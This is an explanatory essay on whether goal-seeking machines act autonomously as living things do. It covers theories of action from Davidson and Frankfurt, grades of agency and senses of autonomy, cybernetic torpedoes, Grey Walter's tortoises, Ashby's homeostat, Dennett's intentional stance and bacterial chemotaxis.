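# Whether goal-seeking robots act autonomously, as living things do

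## The difference between doing something and having it happen

An agent is something that acts, rather than something in which events merely occur. People are agents, and most philosophers would count at least some animals too, but there is little agreement beyond that. Since at least the 1940s, when homing torpedoes and other machines that correct their own course appeared, philosophers, biologists and engineers have disagreed about whether such machines act and, if they do, whether they act autonomously in anything like the way living things do. The dispute now includes computer programs that book flights and write software. It is partly about the facts of particular machines and organisms, but much of it is about what doing something requires, a question philosophers have studied mostly through human examples.

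A woman trips and falls down a flight of stairs. Buster notices how much sympathy she gets and throws himself down the same stairs, skilfully enough that it looks like another accident. Her fall happened to her, whereas Buster's was something he did. The example comes from *Philosophical Theories of Action*, a set of university teaching notes. In *The problem of action* (1988, first published in 1978), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt took the central problem to be explaining this contrast between what an agent does and what merely happens to it.

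The two falls need not differ in the movements themselves, because Buster could match the woman's fall joint for joint. Coordination doesn't separate doing from happening either, since a man who swings on a rope and a man whom somebody else swings may trace the same tidy arc. The difference is still worth finding, because without it a theory of action would have to cover everything that moves, and rocks, plants, continental plates and bacteria move for reasons too different for any single theory to explain.

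### Davidson's answer

Grammar gives no reliable sign of the difference either. "I danced" and "I swooned" have the same form, but only the dancer did anything. Many verbs can describe either case, so someone who rolled out of bed or spilled the coffee may have acted or had an accident. In "Agency", a 1971 essay included in *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) looked for the further information that would settle such cases. Later work on the subject usually starts from this essay or argues against it.

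Donald Davidson considered three ways in which a person can spill coffee. She may spill it intentionally, she may think it is tea and intend to spill the tea, or somebody may jiggle her hand. She spills the coffee in all three cases, but when somebody jiggles her hand, the spill is not her action. The spill is her action when she mistakes the coffee for tea, because although she didn't intend to spill coffee, she did intend to spill what was in the cup, and these are two descriptions of the same event. Davidson concluded that a person is the agent of an event if and only if some description of what she did makes it true that she did it intentionally.

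Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain, but he does not intentionally kill Polonius, although they are the same man. So whether the killing was intentional depends on how one describes it, while whether it was Hamlet's action does not. Davidson's definition also covers mistakes. Misreading a sign is an action, even though nobody can do it on purpose (one can only pretend to), because the reader meant to read the sign and read it wrongly. If an officer aims a torpedo at what he takes to be the *Tirpitz* and sinks the *Bismarck*, sinking the *Bismarck* was his action, because it was the same event as his intentional attempt to sink the *Tirpitz*. Davidson was asking about the officer, which is a separate question from whether a torpedo that steers itself does anything.

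The definition has a gap, which Davidson pointed out himself. Suppose a poisoner doctors a grapefruit and the victim dies. The death is the poisoner's doing because something he did caused it. But the chain has to start with something he does not do by doing something else. For Davidson this was a movement of the body, broadly enough understood to include standing still. Causation explains why the results of that movement are the poisoner's doing, but not why the movement itself is. Davidson thought it was empty to say that the agent himself causes the movement. If the agent's causing it is a further event, one has to ask whether that event is an action too. If it is not a further event, "he caused the movement" only repeats "he made the movement". That left Davidson with the concept of intention, which he thought more obscure than agency, and he called the result disappointing.

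On Davidson's causal theory of action, a movement is intentional when the agent's beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. The qualification "in the right way" is needed because beliefs and desires can also cause a movement by accident. For example, a climber holding another man on a rope might want to be rid of the weight, know that loosening his grip would do it, and be so unnerved by the thought that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement they would have justified, but only by unnerving him, so he did not let go intentionally.

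Davidson despaired of spelling out "the right way" for mental states to cause an action. Keil defends that pessimism in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* and thinks it contains an insight. Frankfurt drew a different lesson.

### Frankfurt's spider

Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action if the agent is guiding it while it is under way. He allowed that actions probably have causes, as other events do, but denied that a movement's history is what makes it an action. On this view, the climber did not perform an action when his grip loosened, because whatever went on in his mind beforehand, he was not controlling his fingers at the time.

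Frankfurt also argued from animals. *Mind and Reality Lecture 11* gives the example of a spider that scuttles across its web, and then somebody picks it up and moves it across the web by hand. The spider's body travels the same way both times, but only the scuttling is something the spider does. Buehler's *Guidance of Visual Attention* adds the case of a jumping spider whose legs contract by reflex when it touches a toxic substance. Nobody else is moving its legs, but the spider isn't guiding them either, so the difference between doing something and having it happen cannot simply be whether the cause is inside or outside the animal.

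*Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* reconstructs the argument as follows. Spiders sometimes act and sometimes merely undergo movements, and the same contrast is found in human lives. Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate, so intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders. Since the contrast is the same in people, intention cannot explain it in people either.

A first-year student questioned whether it is so clear that spiders have no intentions. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* takes up this reply and quotes Robert Jackson and Fiona Cross's 2011 description of experiments on *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders. Each spider started on top of a central pole, where it could see a lure, a dead spider in a lifelike posture, on one of two ramps. The lure was too far away for a leap, so the spider had to climb down to the floor, where it could no longer see the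 lure, and then choose between two poles. Sometimes it had to pass the wrong pole first or start by walking directly away from the prey. Spiders with no earlier experience of these routes chose the correct pole significantly more often than the wrong one.

That is good evidence that *Portia* can select a route in advance. It is weaker evidence of intentions in Davidson's sense, which are thoughts that combine with beliefs and wants to form a reason. Buehler considers it highly unlikely that spiders and their relatives have those. According to the lecture, though, it would be foolish after such results to assume we know that spiders lack intentions.

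Frankfurt faces a more serious difficulty even if spiders lack intentions. Something must then guide the spider's walking, presumably a simpler internal state that represents where it is going. But if simpler states guide spiders and intentions guide people, the contrast between doing something and having it happen might only be similar in the two cases, not the same. Kelley's *A Control Theory of Action* offers what looks like the best reply, which is to compare control to colour. Just as red and blue are different ways of being coloured, control by an intention and control by a simpler state are different ways for a creature to control its own movement. The contrast is then the same at the general level and different in detail. On this view the spider still counts as an agent, though part of Davidson's position may survive, since intention may still mark out one important kind of action.

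The philosopher Kent Bach made a similar case in 1978 using only human examples. People can duck under a flying object or scratch an itch without doing so intentionally. If ducking is still an action, intention is not what makes it one. A defender of Davidson can reply that ducking is intentional under some description, perhaps "keeping my head out of the way", but it is hard to see what in a startled person's mind would match that description.

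Guidance alone is not enough for a creature to be doing something, because the guidance can come from outside. The structure of a web guides a spider's steps, and the turning wheels of an exercise bike guide the legs of a rider strapped to it. The guidance has to be the creature's own, and saying when it is raises much of the original question again. Buehler argues that the whole individual must do the guiding, rather than one of its parts. When a person picks up an apple, her motor system computes how far each finger should bend, but those computations belong to the motor system and she is unaware of them. Buehler suggests that in monkeys and people, guidance belongs to the individual when a central system that coordinates information from the senses and memory controls the process. For other creatures, he only conjectures that some central structure plays a similar part.

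Fast movements are hard to fit into guidance as most people picture it, which is correcting a movement while it happens. A leopard does this throughout a kill, whereas a frog catching a fly with its tongue relies more on aiming and then shooting, as Kelley observes, and it would be odd to say that the frog does nothing. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021), a critical review in the journal *Topoi*, finds the recent versions of Frankfurt's theory problematic and recommends starting instead from the work of Elizabeth Anscombe, who influenced Davidson. Guidance handles animals better than intention does, but nobody has yet defined it in a way that most philosophers accept.

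### Four grades of doing

Some of the disagreement disappears if we accept that there are different grades of doing something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* distinguishes several, from involuntary behaviour up to the acts of self-conscious, autonomous people, and other philosophers have argued for a grade lower than any of these. Four grades are enough to compare organisms with machines.

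The lowest is causing a change, as acid does when it dissolves zinc. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* traces the English word "agent" to a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where it meant a force that can act on matter, and people still speak of cleaning agents. Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and their Actions*, argue that this usage is correct. In their view, an agent is whatever makes things happen, and an action is an agent's causing of an event. They maintain that the action is not itself an event, and that the agent causes the action's result, not the action. This avoids the problem Davidson had found in saying that agents cause their actions. Alvarez and Hyman also hold that nobody can fall intentionally, because falling is never something a person does, so on their view Buster intentionally made himself fall.

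Alvarez and Hyman count acid as an agent when it dissolves zinc. The usual objection is that this is never up to the acid, and they agree, but they think it is enough that the acid has the power to dissolve zinc and uses it. Others object that acid merely reacts to whatever touches it. Everything else does too, to some extent, and a thing can be both active and passive, like a boxer who punches his opponent and gets punched.

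Kelley would still exclude the acid because, on the control theory, an action must be able to succeed by the agent's own lights, and the acid "has no lights at all". Kelley admits to showing only that this is one important sort of action, and leaves the claim that there is no other sort for later work. Every toaster is an agent in the sense that acid is, so the dispute matters little for judging machines.

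The next level is guided, goal-directed activity, and the standard example is a spider walking. The spider controls its movements, which aim at getting it from one place to another. People do a great deal at this level, such as absent-mindedly working a sweet wrapper loose. The lower boundary is unclear, because single-celled organisms also do things that serve their needs, apparently without representing any goal. The philosopher Tyler Burge counts this as a primitive form of agency.

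Intentional action is action for a reason, and we explain it by what the agent believes and wants. The person who drops the zinc into the acid acts intentionally. She could have left it on the bench, and she can usually say why she didn't. Each grade mostly includes the ones below it, but there are exceptions. A guest who refrains from making a scene does so intentionally but, if Alvarez and Hyman are right, causes nothing by refraining.

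The highest grade is self-governed action, which Frankfurt described as acting on a desire with which the agent identifies. A smoker who lights a cigarette while wishing she had no craving acts intentionally, because she wants the cigarette and knows how to light it. But she would disown the desire that moves her. Another smoker, who has thought about the risks and decided that the pleasure is worth them, governs himself in a way that she does not. In *Action, Reason and Will*, Ally takes self-governed action as the model of human action in general and argues that a theory built only from beliefs and desires does not capture it.

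Most disputes about machines fail to distinguish these grades. Suppose two people disagree about whether a robot vacuum cleaner really cleans the floor. One says it does, and may mean that the floor is cleaner because of it, or that it steers round chairs and finds its way back to the charger. The other says it doesn't, and may mean that the robot has no reasons for cleaning, or that it never made a clean floor its own aim. These claims are compatible, so the two may not disagree about the robot at all. They really disagree only if one asserts that the robot has reached a particular grade and the other denies it. Even then, they may be disagreeing about whether the robot has beliefs and wants or whether it is merely convenient to predict its behaviour as if it did, a practice philosophers call taking the intentional stance.

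### Three senses of autonomy

The word "autonomous" causes similar confusion. Engineers call a machine autonomous when it works for a time without human direction. This operational autonomy comes in degrees, and a garden sprinkler on a timer has a little of it.

Biological autonomy is the capacity of a living thing to produce and maintain itself, and to regulate its interactions with its surroundings in order to do so. A cell, for example, makes its membrane from materials it takes in through that membrane. A sprinkler does not produce or maintain itself, however long it runs unattended. Some theorists base an account of agency on this capacity, with three conditions that a bacterium may meet but a torpedo may not.

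Moral and political philosophers usually use "autonomy" to mean a person's self-government, which the reluctant smoker lacks. A prisoner whose guards direct her every hour has very little operational autonomy, but her body still maintains itself, and she may still govern herself in the few decisions left to her. A bacterium has biological autonomy but no desires to identify with or disown. Evidence that a machine is autonomous in the engineer's sense is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it is autonomous in either of the other senses.

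Acting is also different from acting autonomously. The reluctant smoker acts intentionally but doesn't govern herself. A trainee surgeon who follows instructions move by move is acting too, although someone else directs her. The sprinkler has some operational autonomy, since it can run all summer without supervision, but it does nothing beyond causing changes. It waters the lawn even in the rain because nothing in it measures whether the grass is wet. To ask whether robots act autonomously, as living things do, we therefore have to specify which grade of action and which kind of autonomy we mean.

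People who deny that some machine acts, or acts autonomously, generally have a missing ingredient in mind. Nine such conditions come up repeatedly, and each has a case that puts it to the test:

1. steering toward a goal (a homing torpedo and a small light-seeking robot)
2. maintaining oneself (a swimming bacterium)
3. discovering one's own effects (an infant whose kicks move a mobile)
4. making something new (crows, porpoises and children)
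5. meaning something by one's moves (a program that plays the board game Go)
6. learning one's goals (a trained program that learned the wrong one)
7. having something to lose (robots that keep themselves running)
8. choosing one's goals (robots that select what to practise)
9. acting for reasons (language models that operate software and robots)

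## The homing torpedo and the light-seeking tortoise

During the Second World War, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, credits the project with leading Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between the present state of affairs and an intended one. He and Bigelow joined the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in extending the idea from gunnery to animals and people. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued that some machines are purposeful in themselves, and gave the example of a torpedo that seeks its target. Their seven-page essay helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. It also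 suggests a simple condition for acting, which is steering toward a goal.

### The 1943 classification

Rosenblueth and colleagues defined behaviour broadly, as any change in a thing, relative to its surroundings, that an observer can detect from outside. They ignored what the thing is made of and how it works inside so that they could describe a cat and a machine in the same terms. They then divided behaviour into two kinds, divided one of those into two, and so on, making four divisions in all.

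"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour active if the thing itself supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, because the bird only controls energy that stays in the air around it. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". The paper defines a goal as a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. For the torpedo, this is contact with the ship.

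Many machines have no purpose by this definition. Engineers design a roulette wheel to favour no outcome. A clock serves its owner's purposes, but its hands go round without heading for any final position. A gun can also serve a purpose, but it works just as well when fired at random. The torpedo differs because seeking the target is part of how it runs. Rosenblueth and colleagues called such machines intrinsically purposeful, though somebody still had to choose the torpedo's goal and build it in. The goal is therefore not intrinsic in the stronger sense of arising from the system's own organisation.

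The next division is between goal-seeking behavior with and without negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what happens next. If the torpedo points to the left of the ship, the error turns its rudder to the right. A snake's strike at a frog has a goal but probably no feedback, because the strike ends before a signal could travel from the snake's eye through its brain to its muscles.

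"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is inconsistent about whether purposeful behaviour needs negative feedback. It states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need it, but then allows for purposeful behaviour without it. One example, a snake striking at a frog, is not much of a problem, since the snake gets a signal from the frog before it strikes. Another is a machine that someone has set to run into a lamp although it cannot detect light. Only the person who aimed the machine received signals from the lamp, so the machine looks more like the gun than the torpedo.

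Finally, feedback can be predictive. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs toward where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must predict the paths of both the stone and the target. Rosenblueth and colleagues speculated that other mammals can make only low-order predictions, while people can make quite high-order ones. This ranking is about skill, however, so a torpedo that predicted a ship's course would hit more ships but have no more choice about whether to chase them.

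The classification does clear up one old puzzle about purpose. Duke University's *Teleology* lists the homing torpedo alongside bacteria and migrating cells as things that seem to be guided by the future. With feedback, the torpedo's present error turns the rudder, so its steering doesn't have to be caused by a future collision, which may never happen.

### Correcting too much

Suppose a machine measures its error at regular intervals and each time removes a fraction k of it. If the error is now e, the next error is (1 − k)e, and after n corrections an initial error of 10 has become 10(1 − k)ⁿ. The results depend heavily on k:

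| k | First error | After one correction | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 10 | −5 | 2.5 | −1.25 |
| 2 | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| 2.5 | 10 | −15 | 22.5 | −33.75 |
| −0.5 | 10 | 15 | 22.5 | 33.75 |

The error shrinks whenever k is between 0 and 2. At k = 1.5 the machine overshoots, but each error is half the size of the one before. At k = 2.5 every correction is so large that it leaves a bigger error on the other side. If k is negative, the machine turns the wrong way and adds to the error.

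Rosenblueth and colleagues illustrated the fourth of these cases with an imaginary machine that chases a moving light. It overshoots, receives an even stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further and eventually misses. They compared it to a patient with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. The patient shows no obvious problem at rest, but when he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets close, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

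That was an inference from how similar the two failures look. But similar swings can have different causes, and a delay between measuring an error and correcting it will produce them as easily as corrections that are too strong.

The patient also poses a problem for a method that considers only outward behaviour. He is trying to drink, so his movement has a purpose even though it fails. But an observer who saw only a series of growing errors would have little reason to think he was pursuing a goal. To see the movement's purpose, the observer needs to know something about the mechanism or about what the patient wants.

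### What Walter's tortoises did

In December 1949 the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter showed the press two small robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he had built at his house in Bristol with his wife Vivian's help. He called them tortoises because they had shells. The University of Bristol's *Grey Walter and his tortoises* describes them as the first autonomous robots. This is a claim about operational autonomy, since nobody steered them. In *The first biologically inspired robots*, the roboticist Owen Holland compared what Walter said about them with his unpublished notes and with long-exposure photographs. Walter had mounted lit candles on the tortoises' backs, so each photograph shows the robot's path as a streak of light.

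A tortoise's two sensors were a photoelectric cell and a contact that closed when something pushed the shell or a slope tilted it. Two vacuum tubes amplified the signals and operated two relays, which switched the driving and steering motors. The cell was shrouded and turned on the same spindle as the front wheel, so it received light only from the direction the wheel was pointing.

In the dark, the steering motor turned the wheel continuously while the tortoise drove forward at half speed, so it moved in loops. When a moderate light reached the cell, the steering stopped and the driving motor went to full speed. The tortoise usually ran slightly off course because the wheel had stopped at an angle. Once it had strayed so far that the cell lost the light, the steering started again, and the tortoise was normally on a better heading when the cell next detected the light. The process looked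 clumsy, but the error shrank with each correction.

Near a bright lamp, the stronger signal restarted the steering motor at half speed, and the tortoise veered away. If its shell hit something, the contact connected the amplifier's output back to its input, which turned the amplifier into an oscillator. The tortoise then butted, turned and recoiled until it was free, and did not respond to light in the meantime.

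A tortoise moving toward a light would push small obstacles aside, and it sometimes seemed to arrange them neatly against the wall. In his notes, Walter attributed this tidiness to simple reflexes, and negative feedback explains why it was not a goal. The circuit did not register whether the room was tidy, so it would not have corrected an untidy one. Turning the tortoise away from a lamp, however, did trigger a correction.

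Retellings of the tortoises' story tend to focus on their return to the charging hutch. Walter put a charger and a 20-watt lamp inside it. With a fresh battery, a tortoise would veer away from the lamp, but as the battery ran down, the tortoise's amplifiers weakened and the lamp no longer repelled it. It would then run into the hutch, recharge and leave. Carnegie Mellon University's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie* describes this as something the tortoises did.

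Holland considers the scheme satisfactory in principle, but he found no record that the whole cycle ever worked. Photographs show Elsie entering the hutch, attracted by the light. In a BBC newsreel she heads straight for it, but somebody had almost certainly disabled her steering for the shot. Walter admitted that most of his machines, left to themselves, would run out of power before they reached the hutch. The lamp eventually set the hutch on fire, and the replacement hutch never had a charger.

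The evidence for the mirror dance is weaker still. Each tortoise carried a small headlamp that was on while the steering motor ran and went out when the cell detected a light. In front of a mirror, the headlamp's reflection stopped the steering, which turned the headlamp off. With the reflection gone, the steering and the headlamp came back on. *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* reproduces a passage in which Walter described the tortoise as jigging "like a clumsy Narcissus" and suggested that such behaviour in an animal might be accepted as evidence of some self-awareness.

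A surviving photograph shows Elsie moving in a regular zigzag at a mirror, unlike the irregular path in the drawing that Walter published. The brightest light in the scene was the candle on her back, which did not go out. Holland thinks she was probably approaching the candle's reflection and bumping into the glass. *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* describes a 2009 visit to a Bristol laboratory where people working with replica tortoises had reportedly been unable to reproduce the dance satisfactorily.

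Even a well-documented dance would show only that the circuit's output came back as input. The circuit could not distinguish its own headlamp from another lamp that blinked at the right moments.

### Ashby's homeostat

The tortoises' corrections worked because Walter had connected the steering the right way round. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted to know how a brain comes to have connections that work when nobody wires it up. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) gave the example of an automatic pilot whose ailerons are connected in reverse. Here k is negative, so when the plane rolls slightly, the automatic pilot makes it roll further, until the plane is lost.

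Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that could get out of this situation. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent the other three an electric current that depended on how far its magnet had swung from the centre, and these currents moved the other magnets. Whether the machine settled depended on the strength and direction of every connection. Ashby therefore attached a rotating switch with 25 positions to each unit. He took the values for these positions from a published table of random numbers, and the four switches together gave 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations.

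If a magnet swung more than about 45 degrees from the centre, its switch stepped from one position to the next, changing the connections each time, until the magnet came back within that limit. The homeostat thus had two feedback loops, one that corrected the position of the magnets and a second that replaced the first when the first was making things worse.

The earlier arithmetic, in which each correction removes a fraction k of the error, gives a simplified picture of this. If a magnet starts 10 degrees off centre with k = −0.5, its error grows to 15, 22.5, 33.75 and then about 50.6 degrees, which is past the limit, so the switch steps. The next position might set k at 2.5, which also makes the error grow until the switch steps again. If k is then 0.5, the magnet returns to the centre and the switch stays where it is. The machine replaces values that send the magnet past the limit and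 keeps 0.5 without ever calculating that it is a good value.

In one test, Ashby reversed a connection on a single unit, and the first new switch position happened to restore stability. He reversed it again, and three positions failed before the fourth worked. In another test, he tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The homeostat reached settings that were stable with the fibre in place, but the system became unstable when he removed it.

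Ashby argued that animals adapt by the same method. Stentor, a single-celled pond animal, lives in a tube attached to a surface. When an experimenter sends a stream of irritating particles at it, it bends aside, then briefly reverses the current that carries them to its mouth, then contracts into its tube. If none of this works, it breaks loose and swims off. Ashby also discussed a rat on an electrified grill that jumps, squeals and bites at the bars until it happens to press the pedal that stops the shocks. After about ten trials, it usually goes straight to the pedal. He thought that in each case, when a variable the animal's survival depends on moves too far from its normal value, something inside the animal keeps changing until the variable returns.

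The comparison holds for the method of search. Unlike the torpedo, the homeostat found for itself which corrections worked. But Ashby had set the 45-degree limit that determined what needed correcting. A rat that cannot escape the shocks is injured, whereas a magnet could have stayed at 60 degrees without harming the homeostat. Later roboticists met the same difficulty when they gave robots simulated vital variables.

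### Taylor's objections

The American philosopher Richard Taylor thought the 1943 definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he observed that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a motionless object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. The definition of a goal depends on the word "correlation", which Rosenblueth and colleagues never explained and which Taylor took to mean just some mutual relationship. He also doubted that anyone could identify a lifeless thing's goal without tacitly relying on human purposes.

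A clockwork toy car supplies its own energy, crosses the floor and ends up against the wall, in a definite spatial relation to it. Reaching the wall would then seem to be its goal. The natural answer is that the car does not correct its course if someone turns it round, but that answer relies on feedback, so it is not open to anyone who also counts some behaviour without feedback as purposeful.

Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied that October in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They complained that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in their earlier paper and had not said what he took purpose to be. In a passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, they asked readers to imagine a car following a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls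 were guiding it instead of a human driver. It makes very little difference to the man, because if he jumps to the left, the car turns left in either case.

In a rejoinder, Taylor accepted that he should have given his own account of purpose, but denied that the omission had weakened his criticisms. On his account, someone acts with a purpose when he wants something and believes that what he is doing will help to bring it about. The belief may be tacit. A man whose chair collapses believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor also pointed out that an agent does not have to watch his own behaviour to know his purpose.

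He added that the cyberneticians' idea was not new, since the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had reviewed virtually the same thesis in 1917, including the examples of the thermostat and the steam-engine governor. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, Perry provisionally used a different definition, under which an action has a purpose when it happens because it agrees with what the agent expects.

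The car example shows only that two cars can steer alike, which doesn't refute Taylor. Buster's fall down the stairs has already shown that movements can match even when what produces them differs. A driver may be bluffing or may lose his nerve, and a court would want to know what he believed. But Taylor's account doesn't refute the cyberneticians either, because it describes intentional action. A spider steers across its web but, as far as anyone knows, has no beliefs about what it is doing. The self-guided car corrects its movement as it moves, so it has at least the form of guidance. To some extent, the two sides were describing different grades of action.

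### Searching for something that does not exist

Searches for things that do not exist, such as the golden city of El Dorado, are hard to fit into the 1943 definitions. Under these definitions, a goal is a correlation with another object or event, and the explorers could reach no correlation with a city that did not exist. Teleological behaviour also depends on signals from the goal, and El Dorado sent none. Yet the expeditions plainly had a purpose. The philosopher Israel Scheffler made this objection in 1959, using the example of a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole. Taylor's account can explain such cases because people can want, and believe in, something that does not exist. Perry's can too, because people can also expect it.

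Similarly, a tortoise in a completely dark room loops about indefinitely. Walter wrote of his machines exhausting their batteries "in the search for significant illumination", but by the 1943 definitions the tortoise is not searching, because no light is guiding it. This is odd because the same tortoise would count as goal-seeking as soon as somebody lit a candle, without any prior change inside it.

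A defender of the feedback account can locate the goal inside the system. The neuroscientist Henry Yin argues in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* that organisms are collections of negative feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs. If a system controls its inputs, its goal can be a certain level of input rather than an object in the world. A thermostat set to 20 degrees in a house with a broken window still has 20 degrees as its goal, even if the room never gets above 12. On this view, the tortoise in a dark room is searching for light because of how its circuit would respond if light arrived.

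This repair deals with failure quite well, but it leaves open what the system is looking for. During the Second World War, Allied ships towed noisemakers to draw off German torpedoes that homed in on sound. A torpedo that went for the noisemaker made a mistake if its goal was a ship, but succeeded if its goal was a loud noise in the water. It would steer the same way in either case, so we can't tell from its steering which goal it had.

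We can answer the question only by asking what the German navy wanted, and Taylor complained about this sort of borrowing from human purposes. Davidson's officer, by contrast, made a mistake when he sank the *Bismarck* because he himself had meant to sink the *Tirpitz*. The explorers, likewise, were looking for a golden city, not just anything that glittered. An inner setting could stand in for their goal only if it meant a golden city, and negative feedback does not explain how a setting comes to mean one thing rather than another.

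### Whether useful attribution is enough

Rosenblueth and colleagues had written only that purposeful behaviour "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. They admitted that this was vague, but they also insisted that the purpose of a voluntary human act is a physiological fact and not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. They didn't say whether the torpedo's purpose is also a fact about it or a convenient way for us to describe what it does.

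The American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued from 1971 onward that goal-seeking machines and living things differ less than they seem to. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we work it out from the thing's material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer intended, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we ask what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and expect it to act rationally on that basis. Someone playing against a chess computer has little choice but to take the intentional stance, because the computer's circuits and program are too complicated to follow. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett claimed that to have beliefs and desires is simply to be something whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts.

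One worry is that the strategy will work on anything. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett replied that this gains us nothing, since we already knew the lectern would stay put.

The thermostat is a closer case. We can say it turns on the boiler because it "believes" the room is too cold and "wants" it warmer, and this description predicts what happens. Dennett was willing to accept it, but pointed out that such a belief has little content. If someone connected the same device to a water tank, its belief about temperature would become a belief about the water level. With more sensors and more ways of responding, the device would fit fewer situations, and its states would be more specifically about its own surroundings. Dennett saw no point in this progression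 at which real beliefs suddenly replace imitations.

John Searle, another American philosopher, saw the thermostat as a reason to reject this approach. He argued that a theory of mind should first explain the difference between people, who have beliefs, and thermostats, which do not, so a theory that gives beliefs to both has failed. In 1981, Ned Block raised a different problem by imagining a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous list written by its programmers. We could predict its behavior well by treating it as an intelligent speaker, but according to Block it would have the intelligence of a toaster.

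Dennett's best reply is that the patterns the intentional stance picks out are real, not just convenient to assume. He imagined Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's body from physics alone. If they did not see that he was placing an order for shares, they would miss that he could have placed the same order by telephone or in writing, with different movements but the same effect on the market. This reply is strong for the stockbroker, because nobody could understand him without mentioning what he wants. It is less clear that it answers Block, who objects that the right pattern can have the wrong cause.

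The intentional stance is much less useful for predicting the torpedo. A captain who treats it as wanting to hit his ship can predict that it will follow when he turns, but he can predict the same thing from knowing that it steers toward noise. The two predictions differ once he tows a noisemaker. A rational pursuer that reached the noisemaker and found no ship would look elsewhere, whereas a torpedo that missed the noisemaker and could still detect its sound would turn back toward it. The captain can therefore predict the torpedo better from how it works than from what a rational pursuer would believe.

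## The bacterium that swims toward food

*Escherichia coli* is a rod-shaped bacterium, about two thousandths of a millimetre long, that lives in the intestines of people and other warm-blooded animals. It swims toward sugars and amino acids, a behaviour called chemotaxis, and biologists can trace nearly every step from the molecule that arrives at the cell's surface to the motor that changes the cell's direction. The mechanism is much like the circuit of a light-seeking tortoise. Unlike the tortoise and the torpedo, though, the bacterium makes its own parts out of what it takes in, and it decays if it stops doing so. Many biologists and philosophers think this self-maintenance is why a bacterium acts and a torpedo doesn't.

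### Runs and tumbles

*E. coli* swims by turning long, thin filaments called flagella, each with its own motor. While the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell along a fairly straight run. When one or more motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles on the spot. When the bundle re-forms, the cell sets off in a new direction.

In 1972 the biophysicist Howard Berg and his colleague Douglas Brown measured these movements with a microscope that followed one swimming cell at a time. With no attractant present, runs lasted 0.86 seconds on average and tumbles 0.14 seconds. The cells swam about 0.014 millimetres per second, and a tumble turned them by 68 degrees on average. In a gradient of serine, an amino acid that attracts *E. coli*, runs toward higher concentrations averaged 2.19 seconds and runs toward lower ones 1.40 seconds.

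That difference is enough to bring the cell to its food. A cell that made one average run straight up the gradient and one straight down would end up about 11 thousandths of a millimetre closer after a little under four seconds. Real runs go in all directions, so cells climb more slowly. The cell gets closer by tumbling later when the concentration is rising, not by turning toward the food.

To do this, the cell has to register whether the concentration is rising. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed in 1972 that *Salmonella*, a close relative, compares concentrations over time rather than at its two ends. They suddenly mixed the bacteria into a uniform solution with more serine. No direction was better than any other, yet for a while the cells swam on without tumbling. Later experiments showed that the response of *E. coli* depends on the difference between the concentration over roughly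 the last second and that over the three seconds before.

The comparison takes place in the cell's receptors, proteins that span its membrane. Inside the cell, the receptors control an enzyme called CheA. When CheA is active, it attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which drifts to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise. More CheA activity therefore causes more tumbles. When serine binds to the receptors from outside, CheA becomes less active and the cell keeps running.

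A slower process stores the memory. One enzyme attaches small chemical tags called methyl groups to the receptors, and another removes them. The tags make CheA more active, and CheA activates the enzyme that removes them. When serine reduces CheA's activity, removal slows and tags accumulate over several seconds, until CheA returns to its usual activity even though the serine is still there. The number of tags thus reflects the serine concentration a few seconds ago, while the serine on the receptors reflects the concentration now.

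A simplified calculation shows how this works. Let *c* be the effect of the attractant now, *m* the effect of the tags, *a* the activity of CheA and *a*₀ its usual activity. Then

*a* = *a*₀ + *m* − *c*, and d*m*/d*t* = *k*(*a*₀ − *a*) = *k*(*c* − *m*).

If *c* stays constant, *m* catches up with it and the activity returns to *a*₀, whatever the concentration is. If *c* rises at a steady rate *r*, *m* lags behind it by *r*/*k*, so the activity stays that far below normal and the cell tumbles less. For example, if *k* is 0.25 per second and *c* rises by 2 units a second, the lag settles at 8 units.

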